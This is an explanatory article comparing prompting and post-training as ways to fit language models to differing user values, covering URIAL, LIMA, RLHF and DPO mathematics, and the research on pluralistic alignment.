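# In-context learning as a way to fit language models to diverse preferences without post-training

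## Two ways to give a language model values: training and prompting

In-context alignment is the use of instructions and examples in a language model's prompt to make its responses fit stated values or preferences. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training, and on the text so far, which begins with the prompt. Developers can therefore train a value such as caution or independence into the weights, where it affects every conversation, or someone can write it into the prompt, where it affects only what follows. The difference matters most when people want different things, because a company usually runs one set of weights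 for many users, while the prompt can change from one user to the next.

### What training adds to a base model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Sorensen (2025) argues in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that prediction requires a kind of perspective-taking, since a model that predicts what people write has to represent the many values that shape their writing. But prediction does not teach the model to answer questions. Some web pages list related questions without answers, so a base model may respond to a question with more questions, as Han (2023) points out in *In-Context Alignment*.

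Post-training is all the later training that changes the weights to shape behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce chosen responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several responses they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI combined the two in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the reward model. Their labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

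Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get the most weight.

All of these methods can change every weight in the model, but they can also train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA and trains only B and A, which are two thin matrices. For GPT-3, this cut the storage needed for each trained version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can swap adapters, so one base model can support several sets of trained-in preferences, though normally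 only one at a time.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between its input and its next token, and leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activations while it generated text, which shifted the output towards the quality they wanted. The size of such a shift is hard to predict because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the effect of adding a fixed direction, such as this difference, depends on the model's internal state at that point and on what the later layers do with it.

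### What a prompt can carry

In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through instructions or examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made the idea widely known. It tested the model with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), typically 10 to 100. The word "learning" is slightly misleading, because the change in behaviour doesn't last once the prompt is removed.

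In-context alignment uses the same mechanism to shape a model's conduct and values. The simplest form is a written instruction, which developers often place in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and sets the model's behavior throughout. The prompt can also include demonstrations, which pair an example request with a suitable response. The same few demonstrations can precede every user's request, as in URIAL, a ready-made prompt for base models. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that for Llama 2 7B, a small base model, the demonstrations had a larger effect than the system prompt or the chat formatting. That ranking may not hold for a post-trained model, which already follows instructions.

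Demonstrations can also vary with the request. Han used a search model to pick the closest matches to each new request, about nine at a time, from a store of 9,716 prompts with responses. With these demonstrations, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model beat an older OpenAI assistant, text-davinci-003, in 78.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 11.4% without any. With demonstrations picked at random from the same store, it won 62.9%, so most of the gain came from having examples at all and the rest from their relevance. Han also saw a practical advantage in this approach, since every server holds the same weights and requests that call for different alignments can run side by side.

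The last form is a user profile, which describes the person the model is answering and might list facts, tastes or past choices. To describe values, researchers often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction (independent thought and action) and security (safety and stability), tend to conflict. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 values.

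A value profile records how strongly one person holds each value in a scheme like this. Sorensen uses the term more loosely, for a short description of a person's values that a language model writes after reading some of that person's judgements. These descriptions kept over 70% of the information in the judgements that was useful for predicting new ones. They predicted better than demographic facts but less well than the judgements themselves. Their advantage over the judgements is that a person can read and correct them.

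### Two users, one question

Suppose Anna and Ben each ask a model whether to leave a secure job to start a business. They have the same savings, trade and business idea, but Anna's value profile puts security first and Ben's puts self-direction first. If the prompt contains only the question, the model receives the same input from both and can't treat them differently. Both get its default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt names no perspective or preference. In this example, the default is a list of pros and cons that leans towards staying.

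A line stating what the person values most can be added before each question. The weights stay the same, but the probability of every token in the answer now also depends on that line. For Anna, advice to save a year's expenses first, or to test the business at weekends, becomes more likely. For Ben, the answer is more likely to treat a lack of independence in his present job as a real drawback and to plan a way out. Demonstrations would work less directly. Ben's prompt might contain two earlier questions, about a posting abroad and about going freelance, with answers that gave weight to independence, and the model would have to pick up the pattern. In either case, the model returns to its default behaviour in a new conversation without the added text.

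The added line does not determine the right answer. If Anna's employer is close to bankruptcy, her desire for security may be a reason to leave. To serve her, a model has to reason from what she values rather than react to the word "security" by always saying "stay."

Training works on the default itself. Imagine that developers collect comparisons of a cautious and a bold answer to this question, and that 70% of raters prefer the cautious one. Ordinary RLHF gives a response a score that depends on the request and the response, and not on who is asking. Rafailov and colleagues set out the mathematics, from which one can work out what happens to the other 30%. The usual assumption is that the share of people who prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Training then maximises reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a number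 β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum,

odds of cautious over bold after training = odds before training × (70 ÷ 30)^(1/β).

If the odds start out even and β is 1, the trained model gives the cautious answer 70% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1 and the bold answer almost disappears. This calculation is idealised, and real training will not reach the optimum exactly. DPO has the same optimum, so with either method a light penalty can turn a majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the model. Anna happens to get the answer she wants, but Ben and everyone else who asks get it too, and nothing in the prompt explains why.

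Such disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They acknowledged that their model reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, following OpenAI's instructions. They doubted that anyone could train a system to suit everybody's preferences at once, and suggested models that groups could condition, fine-tune or prompt to represent them.

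Training can account for differences between users, but only if it includes information about them. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the personalised reward as a function of the request, the response and the user. One way to apply this is to train one adapter on Anna's choices and another on Ben's. Each would then get suitable advice without a profile in the prompt, provided that each had made enough choices to learn from, and the survey warns that individual users often have not. Another way is to train one model on many people's profiles, each paired with suitable responses. That model learns to follow whichever profile is in the prompt, so Anna and Ben would still have to supply theirs.

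### Drawing out an ability and overriding a default

The job question also illustrates two uses of context that are easy to confuse. Suppose a base model responds to Anna's question with a list of similar questions. A few demonstrations will probably get it to answer instead, because it can already write advice and the demonstrations only need to show that advice is called for. They don't need to include anything about Anna. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this capability elicitation in *Spectrum Tuning*.

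Using Ben's profile is harder, because the model already leans towards caution when it gives advice, and the profile has to change that. In-context steerability is how well a model takes on a perspective or preference supplied in its prompt, even one that conflicts with its default. Sorensen and colleagues describe this ability in Bayesian terms, saying that the model should start with many possibilities open about what the user wants and narrow them as far as the evidence in the prompt warrants, and no further. A model should be confident when it classifies the sentiment of a film review, because the right label is the same whoever asks, but confidence about what people in general want from career advice makes it harder for the model to help Ben.

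So a result about one use is weak evidence about the other. Han's base model became a much more helpful assistant, but the test did not measure whether it could serve two people with opposed values. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training tended to preserve elicitation while weakening steerability, so the two abilities need not improve together.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Giving Anna and Ben different answers is only one way to be fair to people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims, which most later work has adopted.

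Under Overton pluralism, a response presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. On the job question, the response would give the case for staying, for leaving and for starting part-time, regardless of who asked. It is difficult to decide which answers to include, and a poor choice gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

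Anna and Ben's profiles require steerable pluralism, in which the model takes a question and an attribute (a value, a culture, a school of thought) and produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. Somebody has to decide which attributes are allowed, because few people would want a model that adopts any hateful view it is given. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes. For example, the prompt "answer as a Japanese person would" ignores the differences among Japanese people.

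Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If half the working adults in a country would advise staying, 30% starting part-time and 20% leaving, the model's repeated answers should fall in about those proportions. This is useful to a researcher piloting a survey, but it suits Ben badly because the advice he got would depend on chance. Someone also has to choose the population, and the model will reproduce a harmful opinion as faithfully as any other if enough people hold it.

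A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an arithmetical example that can be applied to the job question. If 80% of the security-minded group and 20% of an equally large independent-minded group favour staying, a model that swaps the two figures still predicts 50% overall, which matches the whole population exactly. The paper also distinguishes personalisation from pluralism, because predicting what Ben wants does not show that a model represents the disagreement between people like Ben and people like Anna.

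Some evidence suggests that post-training has reduced distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared human answers to multiple-choice surveys with those of base models and their post-trained versions, using a distance that is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. For US respondents to a survey of global opinion, the distance rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It rose in almost every comparison. The models were small and are now old, but we would expect a change in this direction from the arithmetic above.

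### Where the views part

Researchers take three views of how to fit a model to diverse preferences. Some think prompting is enough, because training on text has already given the model the knowledge and perspectives it needs, and a good instruction, a few examples or a profile will bring them out. Others think a prompt is too weak or too easily lost to rely on, so preferences belong in the weights, whether through post-training for everyone or an adapter for each person or group. A third group would divide the work, with developers training the model to follow values and users supplying those values in the prompt. Xie and colleagues sort existing methods in much the same way, and report that prompts have limited room, that separate parameters for each user add complexity, and that steerable models depend on users to state their preferences. Researchers disagree about whether one prompt can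 serve several values or groups at once, and about which method fits an individual better when there is little information to go on. They also disagree about whether prompting can reduce harmful outputs as reliably as training does, whether a prompted value persists through a long conversation and against the model's defaults, and what resources each approach requires.

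## The view that a few examples in the prompt are enough

People who think a prompt is enough start from what *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that post-training only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. A base model can continue a forum quarrel as readily as a patient explanation, because its training text contained both. On this view, post-training mostly gets it to pick the patient explanation. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to do the same, and the weights might not need to change at all.

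Zhou and colleagues tested whether a small number of examples is enough by training a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, without any RLHF. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the model's answer, or saw no clear difference, in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. In further tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better-written answers improved the results, while more data of the same kind made little difference.

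Those percentages count ties as successes, so they show that the model was competitive with the best assistants of early 2023, not equal to them. The experiment also changed the model's weights, so although it supports the idea that post-training adds little, it does not show whether a prompt could achieve the same effect.

### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. First, the post-trained model answers a request, choosing its most probable token at every step. For each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and check where it ranks the token that the post-trained model chose. If the base model ranks that token first, the position is "unshifted". If it ranks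 the token second or third, the position is "marginal", because the base model could easily have produced it. If it ranks the token any lower, the position is "shifted".

For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, averaged over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and about 8% were shifted. The figures were similar for two other pairs of models. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words rarely shifted. In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the post-trained model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

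This is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the base model always sees the part of the post-trained model's answer that comes before the token it is predicting. By the fiftieth token it is continuing a polite, organised reply that it might never have begun, so its agreement shows that it can continue in an assistant's style once a reply has been started. Lin and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, which is encouraging for prompting because a prompt can supply the start.

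The other weakness is that the method counts every token equally, even though a small share of shifted tokens can greatly change what the model recommends. If 5% to 8% of the tokens in a 250-token answer are shifted, that is about 12 to 20 tokens, and a single "cannot" among them can turn help into a refusal. An answer telling Anna to stay in her job and one telling Ben to leave his could share 90% of their words.

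### Three fixed examples

If post-training changes so little, a prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues' prompt, URIAL, consists of a system prompt and three demonstrations. The system prompt, adapted from one that Meta wrote for Llama 2's chat models, describes the conversation to come and includes instructions to give helpful, polite, honest and harmless answers. In the demonstrations, a user asks about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. In response to the last question, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

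The researchers wrote all the answers in the style people seem to like in ChatGPT: a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list with details under each point, and a short closing summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and reuse the result.

To score it, Lin and colleagues assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 requests. An LLM judge, which is a language model used to score another model's responses, rated each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4 judged 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT judged 200 harmful ones for safety. The averages over all six qualities were:

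| Model | Base model, request in a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored 4.80. About a third of Llama 2 7B's gain came from safety, and the rest from the other five qualities. The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot. With three plainly written examples and no system prompt, the same model scored only 3.18. With three examples retrieved for their similarity to each request, it scored 3.72, still well below its score with the original fixed set. On Mistral 7B, a different set of three well-styled examples did as well as the original (4.64 against 4.63), and eight examples were no better overall than three.

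Several systems score within a few tenths of the maximum, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The judge also rated clarity and engagement, which are close to what the examples were written to display. People agreed with the GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of paired comparisons, so the result isn't just an artefact of the judge. But Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for post-training, which they said might still be needed for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

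### How close the imitation gets

A few months earlier, Han's retrieved demonstrations had raised the Llama 2 13B base model's win rate against text-davinci-003 sevenfold, to 78.4%. That was slightly above Guanaco 13B (76.9%), an assistant fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples, and below Llama 2 13B Chat (84.1%), which Han estimated had used about three million training examples. Guanaco was built on the older Llama 1, so the comparison with it somewhat favors prompting. The gap to the chat model was clearer against a stronger opponent, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, with the prompted base model winning or drawing 38% of the time and the chat model 58%.

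Han's method also depended on the base model. Llama 1 13B had a win rate of only 36.7% against text-davinci-003, although its shorter context window left room for only about three demonstrations, so both the model and the prompt had changed. The prompted Llama 2 was inconsistent when asked to insult the user, sometimes refusing and sometimes complying. Han suspected that this was because the retrieved examples included both refusals and ordinary answers.

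A prompted base model can match a post-trained model's win rate without giving the same answers, as long as a judge likes its answers as much. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the answers more directly by measuring word overlap, the number of distinct word stems that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Because a chat model's own answers to the same question differ, they used its overlap with itself as the target. They then tried a series of prompts on the base model and, for each question, took the closest of five attempts.

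Replacing URIAL's human-written answers with the chat model's own brought the base model closer to the chat model, and choosing demonstrations similar to the question brought it closer still. The best prompt also included a short summary of the answer the base model was meant to imitate. With that prompt, the Llama 2 7B base model's overlap with the chat model on open-ended questions was 0.33, compared with 0.34 for the chat model with itself. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

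Lake and colleagues concluded that post-training captures a useful part of what the base model already does but doesn't extend it. The summaries weaken that conclusion because GPT-4 wrote them from the same answer that the base model then had to reproduce, so the prompt supplied much of the content as well as the style. An ordinary user couldn't provide such a hint. The experiment also compared the base model's best of five attempts with the chat model's average. With the standard URIAL prompt, the base model's answers to the controversial questions scored 4.00 for helpfulness and 3.18 for depth, compared with 4.78 and 4.48 for the chat model's. The experiment does show that a base model can produce answers much like the chat model's, at least for models of 7 billion weights, but it doesn't show how to find a prompt that elicits them without already knowing the answer.

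### Stronger models and second questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, put URIAL through a harder test. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations, each with a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. OpenAI also gave the researchers access to the base version of GPT-4, which it had not released. Some of their results were:

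| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: post-trained | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

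URIAL won on the first question only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in the original study. It lost for every other model, and it lost for all models on follow-up questions, by about four points for GPT-4.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that prompting falls further behind as base models get stronger. The pattern is real but uneven, since Mixtral's gap was modest and the small Llama 2 7B had a large one. The growing gap may be due more to better post-training than to stronger base models. With Llama 2 70B, URIAL matched the post-training of 2023, scoring 7.61 on the first question against 7.37. With Llama 3 70B, URIAL's score hardly moved, to 7.71, while the post-trained score rose to 8.96.

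Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it takes less probable ones more often. A repetition penalty makes it less likely to reuse tokens. Lin and colleagues had used temperature 0 and a mild penalty. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with URIAL, so the three examples added about 0.4 points. At higher temperatures the base model without examples did much worse, while URIAL did worse only at the most random setting and the post-trained model stayed about the same.

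This means the prompt deserves less credit, but it strengthens the claim that the base model could already answer, since it did so without being shown how. It also suggests that post-training has an effect that a comparison of top-ranked tokens would miss. A base model may rank a good token first but still give bad tokens enough probability to spoil a randomly sampled answer, and post-training removes much of that probability.

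Zhao and colleagues tried to improve a weak prompt by adding examples drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. They fitted about 50 into Mistral's context window and more than 200 into that of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on first questions rose up to about 20 examples and levelled off by 30, then fell slightly for Llama 3.1 beyond 100 examples. Scores on follow-up questions fell as examples were added, eventually below those of the base model alone, probably because every example ended after one answer.

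Choosing examples carefully worked better than simply adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example alongside URIAL's three, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MT-Bench's first questions from 6.95 to 7.61 and finally to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the post-trained version. The researchers selected the examples by their effect on this same benchmark, though some of the gain carried over to another one. Turning URIAL's examples into two-turn conversations raised Llama 3.1's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the post-trained model.

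All of these comparisons are between a handful of examples and a company's full post-training. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT on the same data. For Mistral, the two did equally well on first questions up to about 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. For Llama 3.1, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 or more to catch up. SFT did better on follow-ups for both models, although the examples it was trained on, like those in the prompt, contained only single questions. The claim that a few examples in the prompt are enough therefore holds best when only a few examples are available and the conversation is short.

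### Which part of the prompt does the work

Knowing which parts of a prompt affect the model helps explain the plateau. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* tested the parts of URIAL and found that the demonstrations were the most important part for all three Llama 2 models (7B, 13B and 70B). On a sample of just-eval-instruct, the lowest-scoring 7B version with demonstrations averaged 4.19, while the highest-scoring 70B version without them averaged 3.81. With the full prompt, rewording the system prompt or changing the markers between turns made little difference. Replacing the demonstrations' answers with GPT-4's mattered more, hurting the two smaller models but usually helping the largest.

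Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the demonstrations matter. The Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.52 on first questions with no demonstrations, 6.99 with URIAL's three, and 6.94 with only the answers from those three. So nearly all the benefit came from showing the model what a good answer looks like. Mismatched examples, however, were worse than none. The score fell to 5.04 when the researchers moved each answer to the wrong question, and to 4.13 when they used answers from unrelated kinds of task.

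A model that picks up the style of an answer should do well when a request depends on style or only requires knowledge the model already has, and less well when it calls for something else. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* found roughly this pattern on other tasks. On factual questions, the Llama 2 13B base model answered 30.2% correctly with URIAL, compared with 21.8% for the chat model, although the base model did best without URIAL, at 36.3%. On tests of using software tools, the 70B base model scored 57.9 with the best prompt, and the chat model scored 41.3.

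The results reversed on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a length limit. The 7B base model averaged 26.5% with no added prompt, 20.6% with URIAL and 41.5% after Meta's post-training. The examples had made the model sound more like an assistant but follow instructions less well. At 70B, the best prompt raised the base model's score slightly, from 30.9% to 33.9%, but the chat model scored 45.5%.

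### Base models of 2025 and 2026

Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the original GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the results above may not apply to current models. Fewer tests have used newer base models, and most of those have instead measured how much information it takes to bring out what a base model can do.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned that question into a definition. Fix a task, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that can call on the model and reach the target:

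C(task at δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which the score of P, run with θ, is at least δ.

Prompts, training examples and adapter weights all count as part of the program, so they can be compared in bits. In this sense, post-training is superficial for a task if the task is hard without the model but a short program is enough to do it with the model. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program that works, but any working program gives an upper limit.

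With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, no base model in the study scored above 29.6%. Prompts gave most of the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on a small set of examples did so at medium lengths, and adapters did so at the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for IFEval to get their best scores from the smaller Olmo 3 7B base model. After post-training, the model came close to its best score with a program of about one kilobyte.

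This evidence supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. A few hundred bytes can bring out much of a model's existing ability, and post-training makes strong performance far easier to reach. But prompts alone did not reach the highest scores, and post-training also raised the best score a model could achieve. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the best IFEval score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%, which is hard to explain if post-training only selects a format. The developers had included training data for both benchmarks in post-training, so some of that rise may come from training for the benchmark itself.

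*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), an earlier critique, argued that studies such as Lin and colleagues' never measured how much of post-training is superficial. It proposed counting as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its output layer, the last step before the token probabilities, and found that reasoning needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that this method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that knowledge deeper in the network can be just as easy to draw out. The two sides disagree partly about what "superficial" means, but both accept that some tasks need a larger change than others.

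Newer base models also seem to vary in how much they need examples. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), worked examples raised the Llama 3B base model from 56.7% to 73.9% on school mathematics but lowered Qwen3 8B from 97.7% to 93.0%. The effects reversed on medical calculations, where Llama fell from 62.1% to 46.4% and Qwen rose from 52.1% to 72.4%. Across six models and two tests, examples helped in seven cases and hurt in five. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) informally compared sample outputs and found that Qwen3 base models already wrote ordered, informative answers, while Llama 3 base models tended to repeat definitions or echo the prompt. This fits the school mathematics results. A recent base model may already write so much like an assistant that examples add little.

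### Whether an assistant's style helps different users

Almost everything above is about drawing out an ability the model already has, but serving Ben requires overriding the model's default. URIAL gives Anna and Ben the same 1,011-token prompt, so both get a friendly restatement of their question, a numbered list and a summary. Both answers could score 4.7 out of 5 and still lean towards the same advice.

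Lake and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether a few examples are enough to serve users with different preferences. When they asked the Llama 2 base model the same controversial question several times, it mostly took one side or the other and varied between attempts, whereas the chat model usually gave both sides. The base model's variation would be useful for serving users who disagree, but URIAL, a prompt written to produce a good assistant, reduced it. With URIAL, the base model's stance became more consistent between attempts, and the overlap between its answers to open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half of the way to the chat model's 0.34. The prompt's three examples of balanced, list-like advice appear to make the model give every user that kind of advice.

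Lake and colleagues suggested personalisation as a use for in-context alignment but did not test it. They also warned that their results do not show that models will treat diverse viewpoints appropriately, partly because no prompt can bring out a viewpoint that was missing from the base model's pre-training text.

Answers alone work almost as well as full demonstrations, which is less encouraging for Ben. A model that mainly copies the length, tone and layout of his demonstrations would miss the weight they give to independence. The drop on IFEval is also a concern, because a prompt that makes a small model sound helpful but follow explicit instructions less well could also make it follow a stated value less well. Larger models were less affected, and a profile that states what Ben cares about leaves the model less to infer than examples do.

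A fair test would give the same model the same question under opposing profiles and ask people who hold those values which answer they would want. None of the experiments behind the superficial alignment hypothesis did this. They are good evidence that the base model already has the knowledge to advise both Anna and Ben, but much weaker evidence that a few examples will make it give each of them the right advice.

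## The view that preferences should be trained into the weights

A profile can only contain what somebody has managed to write down. Ben might say that he values independence, but not that numbered lists annoy him or that he trusts advice more when it mentions the risks early. He may never have noticed these preferences, but he could still pick the answer he likes better from a pair, and a model can be trained on his picks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, argue for putting preferences in the weights mainly because few users can describe everything that their choices reveal.

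Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives several more reasons to train preferences into the weights. A user's history soon outgrows the context window, and summarising it to fit loses detail. Prompts can change a model's surface behaviour, but it is hard to change how the model reasons without training. A trained model also applies what it has learned without the user having to write a careful prompt each time. On a phone, a long prompt also delays every response and leaves less room for the conversation, as Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*.

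The claim about depth has the least support. Gârbacea cites no experiment for it, and it is in tension with the evidence that a short prompt can achieve much of what post-training does. But that evidence was about general helpfulness, and overriding a model's default may well need a deeper change.

Gârbacea calls prompting and training complementary. The best system would probably use prompts for the immediate situation and training for stable, long-term preferences. Augenstein and colleagues divide the work in the same way. They would train how someone usually writes to friends into the weights and put the details of this week's party invitation in the prompt. The remaining dispute is over where a lasting preference such as Ben's belongs.

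### Why pooled training favours a majority

Gârbacea mainly objects to training on everyone's preferences at once. In ordinary RLHF, most of the harm to the minority comes from optimising the reward, not from learning it.

Li and colleagues prove that the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another will equal the share of raters who chose the first. They call this majority voting, but the reward model still preserves a 55 to 45 split. It just doesn't record which raters chose which answer.

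Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the optimisation as a search for the model π that maximises

average reward of π's answers − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π gives every answer the same probability as π_base and grows as the two move apart. Here π_base is whatever model the training starts from, usually one that has already gone through SFT. The number β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the size of the penalty, so their β of 0.1 corresponds to 10 here.) For a request x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), the solution is

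π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales. When comparing two answers, Z(x) cancels out, and only the starting odds and the gap between the rewards matter.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the cautious and the bold answer to the job question, and the cautious one has a reward 0.2 higher. The odds after training are exp(0.2 × β) to 1:

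| β | Odds of cautious over bold | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 20 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

On the usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices, a gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of raters preferred the cautious answer, so at β = 20 the model gives an answer almost every time even if only a narrow majority preferred it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe this as the normal result of optimising the objective correctly, because the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the best model with no penalty gives the top-scoring answer every time.

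The starting model can also put a minority at a disadvantage. If it gives the bold answer only 10% of the time and the raters are evenly split, the rewards are equal and the bold answer stays at 10%, no matter how high β is. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model almost always gives one answer and training doesn't change that, whatever the minority prefers.

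In this idealised calculation, the larger group of raters gets more than its share whenever β is above 1 and the answers start out equally likely. Gârbacea adds that one person may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style, in which case the model suits them badly in several ways at once.

One fix, from GX-Chen and colleagues, is to raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers end up equally likely. That would bring the bold answer back, but Ben would get it only by chance. To give it to him reliably, the model needs some information about who is asking.

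### Learning a representation of each user

Li and colleagues' remedy is personalised DPO, or P-DPO, which keeps one model for everybody and learns a small representation of each user. A language model normally starts by turning each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. P-DPO places ten extra vectors in front of the request. These "soft tokens" don't stand for words, and training sets their numbers directly.

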